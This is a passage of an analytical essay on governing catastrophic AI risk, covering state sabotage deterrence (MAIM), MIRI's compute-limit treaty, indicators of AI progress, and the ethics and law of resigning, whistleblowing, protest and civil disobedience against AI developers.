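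The record is also a poor guide to which AI projects a government would attack to prevent an accident. States have mostly attacked the nuclear programmes of old enemies and autocrats, which makes some sense when the danger comes from the owner's intentions. But the risk of an accident depends on how the developer builds and tests its system. A government that chose targets the same way might bomb a careful project in a hostile country and tolerate a reckless one run by an ally.

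Finally, most of the targets in this record had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. According to Fuhrmann, the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, after China had the bomb, and some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but neither government attacked. The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

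## How near is an AI project, and what should trigger state action?

AI projects have no point of completion comparable to a nuclear programme's first working bomb. Many companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, but they define it differently. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AGI has no clear finish line and name three critical capabilities to watch for instead: carrying out highly sophisticated cyberattacks, matching expert virologists, and doing AI research without human help.

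A system could have one of these capabilities without the others, and none of them is the same as being able to cause a catastrophe. A project might gain that ability before its developer considers it finished, for example while staff are using an early version inside the company. It might also gain it after training. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, says that developers keep extending a trained model's abilities in ways they can't entirely foresee. Outsiders therefore have to judge closeness from indirect signs.

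### What the indicators show

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and at more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

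Beyond that ceiling, governments have to extrapolate. METR's January figures imply that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time closer to four months. Starting from 16 hours, a model would reach a month of full-time work in about ten months at the faster rate and thirteen at the slower, and a year of work in about 20 or 28 months. But the true starting point may be higher, and nobody knows whether a catastrophe requires an AI that can do a week of work unaided or a decade of it. The horizon also measures only ability on well-defined tasks, not what an AI would do with that ability.

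Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. AI-led research is closer to what people fear, because AI that improves AI could greatly speed up progress. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the figure covers only one company.

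The index could also mislead a government about how much time is left. Suppose, as a simplification, that Claude did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. If Claude's share were 26 percent, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 90 percent it would be ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. An error of a few percentage points in the index therefore makes little difference now, but would make a very large one as Claude's share approached 100 percent.

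In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met one of its own goals by building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company may miss that date, but a parliament that needs nine months to pass a law would have to start by June 2027 to be ready in time.

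Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. It is the easiest of these indicators for outsiders to check, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. But it is only loosely related to what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer design behind today's language models reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

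Outsiders may not notice such a jump until a product appears. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than leading American ones. Senior American officials said they were surprised, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

### What outsiders cannot see

METR needs access to a model to test it, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are available only because the companies chose to publish them. A hostile foreign government would have to rely on evidence about chips, buildings and electricity use, and on reports from its spies.

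Even the chips are hard to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could find owners for many of the remaining 4.5 million, but around a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

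Researchers conclude that satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, if nobody is hiding them. A data centre with 1,000 chips looks much like any other commercial building, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Outsiders can't rule out that a state is hiding a data centre with 100,000 chips, though concealing one that large would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than is possible with these public methods.

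Finding the building doesn't show what the chips are being used for, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer millions of customers' questions. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors base their strategy on the prediction that the threat of sabotage would keep states from seeking dominance through AI. They think a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that its rivals would not trust a promise to use it peacefully. Rivals would also fear that the country might lose control of it. Large AI projects are currently vulnerable to interference, so rivals would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and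 his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

MAIM threatens action before a project succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less encouraging now that the attacks have left inspectors unable to locate Iran's uranium.

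MAIM is meant to prevent domination by a rival as well as accidents. If a developer could prove that its superintelligence would obey it perfectly, rivals would no longer need to fear a loss of control, but they would have more reason to fear being dominated. Safety test results that might lead a regulator to let a project continue could therefore make a rival state more eager to stop it.

Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's progress for MAIM to work. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that a rival has started the kind of project that would justify sabotage. Intelligence agencies would detect such a project 80 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. Only about 14 percent of alarms would then be correct (0.016 / 0.114), so a state that attacked after every alarm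 would usually attack a project that had not crossed the line. AI Frontiers also warns of a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' AI work and prepare to disrupt it. They think MAIM adds a way to manage the conflict by having states discuss which projects they consider unacceptable, respond in small steps before large ones, and gradually let each other inspect their data centres.

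This reply depends on states being ready to sabotage each other anyway. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford complains that it is unclear whether MAIM is meant as a forecast or a recommendation. If it is a correct forecast, rules for managing sabotage can only help. But MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, we don't already see states threatening or sabotaging AI projects to stop progress. If states would otherwise leave each other alone, encouraging them to make threats could create the danger that the rules are supposed to manage.

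### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a project worth sabotaging is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with no human help. MIRI considers this too late to act, because such a project might already be close to superintelligence. It might also be impossible to tell when a recursion has begun, because developers hand over their research to AI gradually. A rival would have to decide at what point between Anthropic's 26 percent and full automation the threat applies.

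MIRI also finds the plan circular. States need inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but they are supposed to get those inspections by threatening to sabotage a rival that crosses it. MIRI would prefer an earlier line that is easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would mean losing some of the benefits of advanced AI for a while.

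In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Laws likewise use words such as "reasonable" without defining them precisely.

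The cyberattack example is weaker than it looks, because a country that shuts down another's power grid knows that it has attacked, while a company that automates a little more of its research each month may never think it has done anything provocative. Vague laws work partly because courts clarify them over time, and MAIM has no court. Hendrycks and Khoja expect talks between states to provide that clarity instead, with early, mild sabotage as a signal if talks fail, but a rival could easily misread the signal.

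### Would the threat stop anyone?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project but not end it. In war games that the MIRI author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither stopped the other.

A state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, according to analysts at RAND, an American research institute, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Suppose success would be worth a hundred times what the project costs, and failed sabotage does no damage. If the only penalty for trying is losing the project, sabotage would have to work more than 99 percent of the time to make trying not worthwhile. States could strengthen the threat with other punishments, but MIRI thinks this would greatly increase the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

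Threats also encourage secrecy and haste, as in de Garis's story of a first strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very hard to sabotage covertly, only the threat of open military attack will be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and slows it down. If a state protects its project anyway and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn something about its intentions. But a company also needs strong security to stop criminals from stealing a dangerous model, and a nervous rival may not be able to tell whether the security is meant to stop theft or sabotage.

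Their most persuasive reply is that even if MAIM doesn't prevent superintelligence, it might steer states away from the riskiest methods and provide a few years to build a system of inspections.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and his co-authors, all at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that would act much earlier. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. People could still use existing models, but no one could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

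Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would reduce the compute needed and soon stop the limits from being effective. If a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations today, and that requirement fell to a third of its previous level each year, a limit of 10²⁴ would prevent the system for a little over six years and a limit of 10²⁶ for about two.

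Some proponents of a halt want it to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Chips will also have spread further by then.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, someone else might catch up within a couple of years. A treaty that covers every country avoids most of this problem, but it also has to restrain states that refuse to sign. The coalition would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against those states, and could go on to disrupt their AI projects by other means.

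Low limits leave a wide margin before the danger point but are harder to enforce. The next table gives rough training times, assuming each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The last column summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's findings.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
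| 1,000 | about a month | about 80 years | hard, even if nobody hides it |
| 10,000 | about three days | about 8 years | mostly, if nobody hides it |
| 100,000 | about seven hours | about 10 months | usually, though a hidden one can't be ruled out |

A site that outsiders would struggle to notice could therefore break MIRI's limit in a month, but would be useless for a run a thousand times larger. Inspecting known sites is easier than finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips is also easier, because only a few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving existing chips in place also gives a head start to any state that abandons the treaty. Dismantling the chips and the factories might force such a state to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they think dismantling would make the treaty harder to agree on.

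They justify this by arguing that a ten percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. By that comparison, a one percent chance would be unacceptable too. But those precautions are mostly rules that governments impose on their own industries, such as nuclear power. The comparison therefore supports strict regulation at home better than it supports force against a country that never agreed to the treaty.

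### The rogue data centre

Yudkowsky was explicit about that last step in a 2023 article for *TIME*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent those training runs.

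Many people took this as a call to bomb data centres. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he explains that he meant conventional force by states, as a last resort, to protect a ban already in effect. The force should be predictable, so that everyone knows how to avoid it. He wants the line drawn "sharply and conservatively", because nobody knows how much further AI can advance before something goes badly wrong. He also thinks plain words make war less likely. He thinks Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 invaded their neighbours partly because they misunderstood how other countries would respond.

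His hardest case is North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He would have the great powers warn North Korea that they will destroy the site unless the regime shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would accept that risk rather than let the data centre keep running.

Suppose such a strike had a one percent chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, or ten million expected deaths. Even if the strike were certain to stop the run, it would be worth the risk only if the run had at least a 0.125 percent chance of killing all eight billion people. A run just above MIRI's limit would probably carry a far smaller risk. The case for the strike therefore has to be that tolerating one violation would encourage others, until somebody trained a dangerous system.

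That may be a good reason to threaten a strike, since the threat may never have to be carried out if everyone believes it. It is a weaker reason to strike after the threat has failed. States that enforce a conservative limit may risk nuclear war over a model that is nearly harmless in itself.

### A halt or mutual threats?

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a coordinated halt with a world they call "Threat of Sabotage", which closely resembles MAIM. They rate the risks of losing control of AI and of war as low under a halt. Under mutual threats, they rate the risk of losing control as medium and the risk of war as high. In both cases, they rate the risk of the world getting stuck with a bad regime as medium and the risk of misuse as low.

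These ratings are the judgments of two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, and apply to a halt that countries have already agreed on. Barnett and Scher concede that reaching such an agreement would be difficult, whereas mutual threats need little cooperation. A government choosing what to do next has to consider the chance that negotiations fail.

One proposal is to start by building an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technology that would let countries halt AI development together if they decided to. People who disagree about whether the risk is one percent or ten could both support this, because preparing to stop does much less harm than stopping. It would also help with the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that by the time a technology's harms are clear, the technology is often too entrenched to control easily.

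Mutual threats might also eventually push states towards inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this, and Barnett and Scher list the transition among the questions that need research. But mutual threats are stable only if rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them, and both abilities could disappear as the technology changes.

### Powers that already exist

Governments have less power over AI projects than any of these proposals would give them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission can ask the developer to restrict access to the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover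 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power mainly controls who can offer a model in Europe. A foreign developer could leave the European market and finish its project, or keep a dangerous model for internal use. American measures, such as the export-control directive of June 2026, have similar limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but doesn't let the state order a halt.

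In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter's example of "close" is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI is not known to have invoked this clause, and it is unclear how far the company still considers itself bound by it. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and outsiders could do little to enforce the promise.

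### Do these triggers avoid the threshold problem?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals. Only four give a compute limit, and the strictest limits in those four range from 10²⁴ (MIRI) to 10²⁷. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), one of the proposals at the upper end, would set up an international agency to oversee large AI systems.

| Proposal or rule | What triggers action | What may follow |
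|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | a bid for dominance, above all fully automated AI research | sabotage, in escalating steps |
| Scher and colleagues | training above 10²⁴ operations | a ban, then sanctions and finally disruption |
| *Keep the Future Human* | training above 10²⁷ operations | a ban |
| EU AI Act | duties above 10²⁵ operations, then a breach or serious concern | restriction or withdrawal from the EU market |
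| OpenAI Charter | a careful rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years | OpenAI stops competing and helps |

None of these triggers is a probability of catastrophe. The only percentage, in OpenAI's Charter, is the probability that a rival will succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Compton's limit of three in a million as a guide to how much risk of losing control is tolerable, but not as the trigger for the sabotage.

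A compute limit is easier to enforce than a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe, because inspectors can count chips and estimate how many operations a developer used. People can also agree on a compute limit without settling how dangerous AI is.

Suppose one adviser thinks that training a model with 10²⁶ operations carries a one percent risk of catastrophe, and that no one should accept more. Her colleague puts the risk at only 0.1 percent, but won't accept more than that. Both will vote for a limit of 10²⁶. Similarly, Scher and colleagues hope to win support from people who don't expect AI to escape control but worry about unemployment or war.

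But the two advisers each needed a probability to arrive at their number, even though the treaty doesn't mention one. The choice between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ depends partly on how dangerous people think a given amount of compute is, and partly on how much danger they will accept for the benefits of AI. If a treaty gives only the final number, it is hard to tell which of these its supporters and critics disagree about.

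The compute limit also goes out of date as algorithms improve. Suppose the first adviser thinks risk is proportional to compute, and accepted a limit of 10²⁶ operations because it meant a one percent risk. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in two years will match one that would need 9 × 10²⁶ today. By her own estimate, the same limit would then allow a risk of about nine percent.

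Scher and colleagues would allow changes to their limits, and the agency in *Keep the Future Human* could lower its limits to compensate for better algorithms. Whoever changes a limit will have to decide each time how much risk is acceptable, and countries that agreed on the first limit for different reasons may not agree on the next one.

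## What may people do peacefully when the risk is low?

Governments may take years to agree on a compute limit, if they ever do. In the meantime, AI company staff and ordinary citizens can act on their own estimates of the risk. They can refuse to work on a project, criticise it, sue its developer or sit down in front of the office door, but they can't order the developer to stop. Whether a one percent risk justifies one of these measures depends mainly on who the measure would harm if the project would have been harmless, and on whether anyone could undo that harm.

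| Measure | Who loses if the project was harmless | Can people undo it? | Is a one percent risk enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a job | mostly the person who declines | usually | yes, and so is a smaller one |
| Resigning | mostly the person who resigns | partly | yes |
| Whistleblowing | the developer, and anyone whose secrets come out | no | depends on what comes out, and to whom |
| Public criticism | the developer, in reputation | partly, by a retraction | yes, if the critic is honest about the number |
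| Boycott | the developer and its staff | yes | yes |
| Lawful protest | people nearby, briefly | yes | yes |
| Lawsuit | the developer, which has to defend itself | mostly | enough to sue, perhaps not to win |
| Campaign for binding rules | few people, until it succeeds | yes, but repealing a law is slow | enough to campaign; each rule has its own threshold |
| Civil disobedience | people in the way, and the protesters | mostly | disputed |

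### Refusing and resigning

Nobody has a right to another person's labour, so a programmer may turn down a job at an AI company however small the risk, or for reasons unrelated to risk. It is harder to say when she has a duty to refuse, because that depends on how much her work would add to the danger and what she would give up by refusing. If a hundred other people could do the job equally well, her refusal would change little. But if she takes the job, she may still share responsibility for what the staff do together, even if her own contribution is small.

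Resigning is a little harder to justify, because colleagues may depend on the person who leaves. It is also harder to reverse, since someone who resigns in public may never be hired back. But the person who resigns bears most of the loss. Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and needed to stay for six before any of his stock vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

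Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. He was objecting to the race itself, not to misconduct, so someone who thinks the race is worth running could accept all his facts and stay at the company.

IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon called for more coordination between companies and suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do. So one of the replies collected in The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* isn't quite fair in accusing him of using the attention to offer "zero solutions". In any case, a person can refuse to take part in a gamble without knowing how to end it.

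### Whistleblowing and public criticism

Whistleblowing affects the developer's right to confidentiality, and it cannot be undone once the information is public. What the whistleblower reveals matters most. Suppose an engineer learns that her company has hidden a failed safety test. A risk of catastrophe well below one percent could justify telling a regulator, who can check her claim before acting. If she publishes the model's design to prove her point, she may help a less careful developer build the same system, and the more likely the completed system is to cause a catastrophe, the worse that would be.

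California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes a similar distinction. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't define that danger by a percentage. An engineer with a failed test result probably has something specific enough to report, but a colleague who only believes that superintelligence has a one percent chance of killing everyone may not.

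People can criticize a project publicly without using secret information, and the developer can respond. The main danger is that a mistaken alarm makes people less likely to believe the next one. Critics can reduce that danger by stating how likely they think a catastrophe is. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but "could" can mean a one percent chance or a fifty percent chance. Evan Hubinger's reply from inside Anthropic was more useful in this respect because he gave a figure of more than ten percent. Coxon also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

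Coxon also repeated what colleagues had told him, including that they call the next year or two "crunch time". This falls somewhere between criticism and whistleblowing. His colleagues may feel he betrayed a confidence, but the public has a strong interest in knowing whether experts tone down their warnings when they speak to the press.

### Should cautious people stay at AI companies?

Coxon and Hubinger agree that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger leads its alignment research. Their different jobs may be part of the explanation. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which gives a model most of its abilities. Hubinger's job is to make the models safer, and staying in that job is much easier to defend than staying in Coxon's.

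People who stay at an AI company can object to a dangerous decision before the company makes it, and they can study models that outsiders never see. Staying also affects the mix of views inside the company. Suppose half of the staff put the risk of catastrophe if the project is completed at 10 percent and the other half put it at 0.1 percent. If the first half resigns on principle, the average estimate inside the company falls from about 5 percent to 0.1 percent, although the project is no safer.

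People who leave reply that a respected safety team helps the company recruit, raise money and reassure regulators. Safety research can also make a model easier to sell. Staff who own stock gain when the company's value rises, which makes it harder for them to conclude that the company should stop. The argument from influence can also keep someone at the company indefinitely, because each bad decision may seem less important than the chance to affect the next one.

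An example with invented figures shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a safety researcher's work would lower the chance that the completed project causes a catastrophe from 10 to 9.9 percent, but her reputation would raise the chance that the company completes it from 50 to 51 percent. If nobody else would build such a system, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 10 = 5 percent without her and 0.51 × 9.9 ≈ 5.05 percent with her, so she should leave.

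Now suppose that if her company fails, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival completes an equally dangerous project that doesn't benefit from her research. The overall risk is then 9.5 percent without her (5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10) and 9.46 percent with her (5.05 + 0.49 × 0.9 × 10). She should stay, because her company's failure would hardly make the world safer.

The answer in each case is the same if every risk is a tenth as large. Whether the risk is ten percent or one percent therefore affects how much her decision matters, but not which option is better. Two colleagues arguing about whether to resign should spend less time on the probability of extinction and more on who would replace them and whether the company has ever changed a major plan because its safety staff objected.

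She should also compare the job with her best alternative. A university or nonprofit may let her do much of the same research without helping a developer's reputation, though with less access to the newest models. If she takes the company job, she could write down in advance what would make her leave. Neel Nanda says he would leave if he no longer believed his work directly lowered the risk. That condition is reasonable, but he has to judge for himself whether it has been met. A condition that other people can check, such as the company releasing a model that failed its own safety tests, is harder to explain away.

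Staff can also stay and object together. The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" came from people who work at AI companies. A letter like this lets them put their views on record without giving up their access. Signing may annoy their employer, but it violates nobody's rights and they can change their minds later, so a one percent risk of catastrophe is enough to justify it.

Collective action also reduces the problem of replacement. One engineer who slows down her own company may only help its rivals, but engineers at several rival companies could press all of those companies to slow down at once. A letter, however, commits nobody to anything, and an employer that expects every signatory to keep working can acknowledge their concern and continue. A promise to stop work if enough colleagues at other companies do the same would put more pressure on employers, but the signatories would lose much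 more if they were wrong.

### Customers, protesters and plaintiffs

A one percent chance of catastrophe is easily enough to justify cancelling a subscription, because customers take away only their own money and can come back next month. But a boycott can reward developers for keeping quiet about risk, if customers leave a company whose staff admit to a ten percent chance of catastrophe for one whose staff say nothing.

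Lawful protest inconveniences other people slightly more, because they have to put up with noise and crowds. If the danger isn't real, the harm is still only a few afternoons of wasted time. For example, Pause AI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune (2026).

A hunger strike is legal too, but it can permanently harm the striker. In 2025 Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban, fasted outside Anthropic's offices and demanded a meeting with its chief executive. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that he stopped after 30 days without an answer because his body "was beginning to shut down". He risked mainly his own health, which he had a right to do. But the strike may not have been wise,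 because a chief executive who gave in to one hunger striker would encourage others with opposite demands.

People may sue a developer on fairly weak evidence, because a judge must hear both sides before forcing the developer to act, which protects the developer against a plaintiff's mistakes. Winning is much harder. In 2010 an American appeals court rejected an attempt to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that the plaintiffs thought might destroy the earth. The judges said that a speculative fear of future harm gave the plaintiffs no right to sue. But in 2006 another appeals court let an environmental group sue over a lifetime risk of skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000. The important difference was that accepted science had been used to quantify the cancer risk. A one percent risk from AI is far larger than 1 in 200,000, but a court may still call it speculative.

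Plaintiffs therefore tend to sue over something other than the danger, and the court doesn't consider it. Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its original mission by adding a for-profit arm. The judge limited what Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness, could say about extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. ABC News reported that she also told the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers. In May 2026 she dismissed the suit after a jury found that Musk had filed it too late, according to PBS. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, says Musk wanted to hobble a competitor. Courts have good reason to be careful about such suits, because a rival developer can cite public safety too.

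A small risk can also justify campaigning for a law, because the campaigner only asks and legislators can refuse. Each proposed law still needs its own justification. A one percent risk seems enough to justify making developers publish their safety tests, but a ban on all large training runs would delay useful medicines and put people out of work even if the danger weren't real. Someone who puts the risk at one percent can still honestly campaign for a ban, as long as she tells legislators her estimate and lets them decide how much it matters.

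### Breaking the law in public

Civil disobedience is harder to justify than lawful protest because it imposes burdens that others have a legal right to be free of. The philosopher John Rawls described it in 1971 as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. He thought people who accept the legal consequences show that they still respect the law in general.

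Several AI protests in the United States have been nonviolent sit-ins or blockades. In August 2026 police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour sit-in (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). In February 2025 members of Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Levy (2025) quotes Reichstadter, who also faced charges over a blockade there, as willing to do "whatever it nonviolently takes".

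People with opposite opinions about AI can use the same argument to justify a blockade. Someone who sees a one percent risk of extinction could argue that keeping 500 people out of their office for a morning is trivial if it reduces that risk even slightly. Someone who thinks a safe AI would prevent most deaths from disease could block the entrance to a regulator that delays it, and argue that a lost morning is trivial compared with millions of lives. If every group that fears a one percent chance of catastrophe may shut a building, the most determined group decides what happens.

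A one percent chance of catastrophe doesn't rule out civil disobedience, but it favours protests that seek public attention over those that try to impose a result. Protesters who have already tried legal methods could hold a short sit-in that endangers nobody, which leaves the decision with the public. A blockade meant to stop the work is harder to defend. It is also unlikely to succeed, because staff can work from home and the models run in data centres elsewhere.

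### The necessity defence

Some protesters use the necessity defence to argue in court that they should not be punished at all. This defence excuses people who commit a crime to prevent a greater harm, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a snowstorm. In Washington State, defendants must show that they reasonably believed the crime was necessary to avoid or reduce a harm, that this harm was greater than the harm from breaking the law, that they hadn't caused it, and that they had no reasonable legal alternative. Federal courts also require the harm to be imminent, and ask whether the defendant could reasonably expect the crime to prevent it (Vachon and Hamilton 2024, *The Climate Necessity Defense*).

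Climate activists have tested the necessity defence for nearly two decades. In Britain, a jury acquitted activists who had painted the prime minister's name on a coal plant in 2007. In Massachusetts, a judge found 13 people who had blocked a gas pipeline not responsible because of necessity, though prosecutors had already reduced the charges to a civil offence. An Oregon jury split five to one in favour of acquitting protesters who had built a garden on an oil company's railway tracks. But many judges never let a jury hear the argument. Legal Newsline reports that they often find climate change too gradual to count as imminent.

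The most helpful ruling for protesters concerns George Taylor, a minister who stood on railway tracks in Spokane in 2016 to protest against coal and oil trains. A lower court had barred his defence, reasoning that there are "always reasonable legal alternatives to disobeying constitutional laws". In *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court*, Justice Owens (2021) rejected that rule, writing for Washington State's Supreme Court that an alternative which has repeatedly failed is not reasonable. Taylor had spent years writing to officials and supporting ballot initiatives, so he was entitled to put his defence to a jury.

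The ruling leaves open what counts as failure. A campaigner who keeps losing votes may have had a fair hearing but not persuaded people. AI protesters would also find it harder than Taylor did to show that legal methods are futile, since their movement is only a few years old and both California and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI.

Recent protest trials in England have had mixed results. A judge barred two students who had sprayed paint on an Oxford library from arguing at trial that their action was proportionate or that they believed the owner would have consented, according to the climate group Just Stop Oil (2026). Both received suspended sentences in September 2026. Two months later, a jury cleared five activists of conspiring to smash windows at a newspaper company's headquarters, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy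 in “Victory for common sense”* (2026). English juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell from an acquittal whether the jurors thought the protest was necessary.

### The Stop AI trial

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Altman, but the court quashed the subpoena. Russell testified for her instead. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on four misdemeanour counts, including trespass and interfering with a business. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that the jury rejected the necessity argument.

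The judge dismissed the interference count on free speech grounds and sentenced Kaufmyn to two weeks in jail. She was due to serve seven days, starting on 14 August. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, and her lawyer planned to challenge that order. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* describes her as probably the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development.

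A few hours' obstruction is a much smaller harm than even a one percent chance of extinction, so the size of the risk was probably not the weakest part of her defence. It is much harder to show that the blockade was needed. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, police told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, where they could have been heard legally. Moving there would not have stopped OpenAI's work, but the chain didn't stop it either, because the police soon cut it.

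Vachon and Hamilton write that courts are more receptive to climate activists who interfere directly with the source of a harm than to those who only draw attention to it. Yet drawing attention usually does less damage and leaves the decision to others. A mild protest can therefore be harder to excuse legally even though it is easier to defend morally. Kaufmyn seemed to accept this before her trial, when she said she was willing to take the consequences and mainly wanted to spread the message.

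### Do these measures work late in a project?

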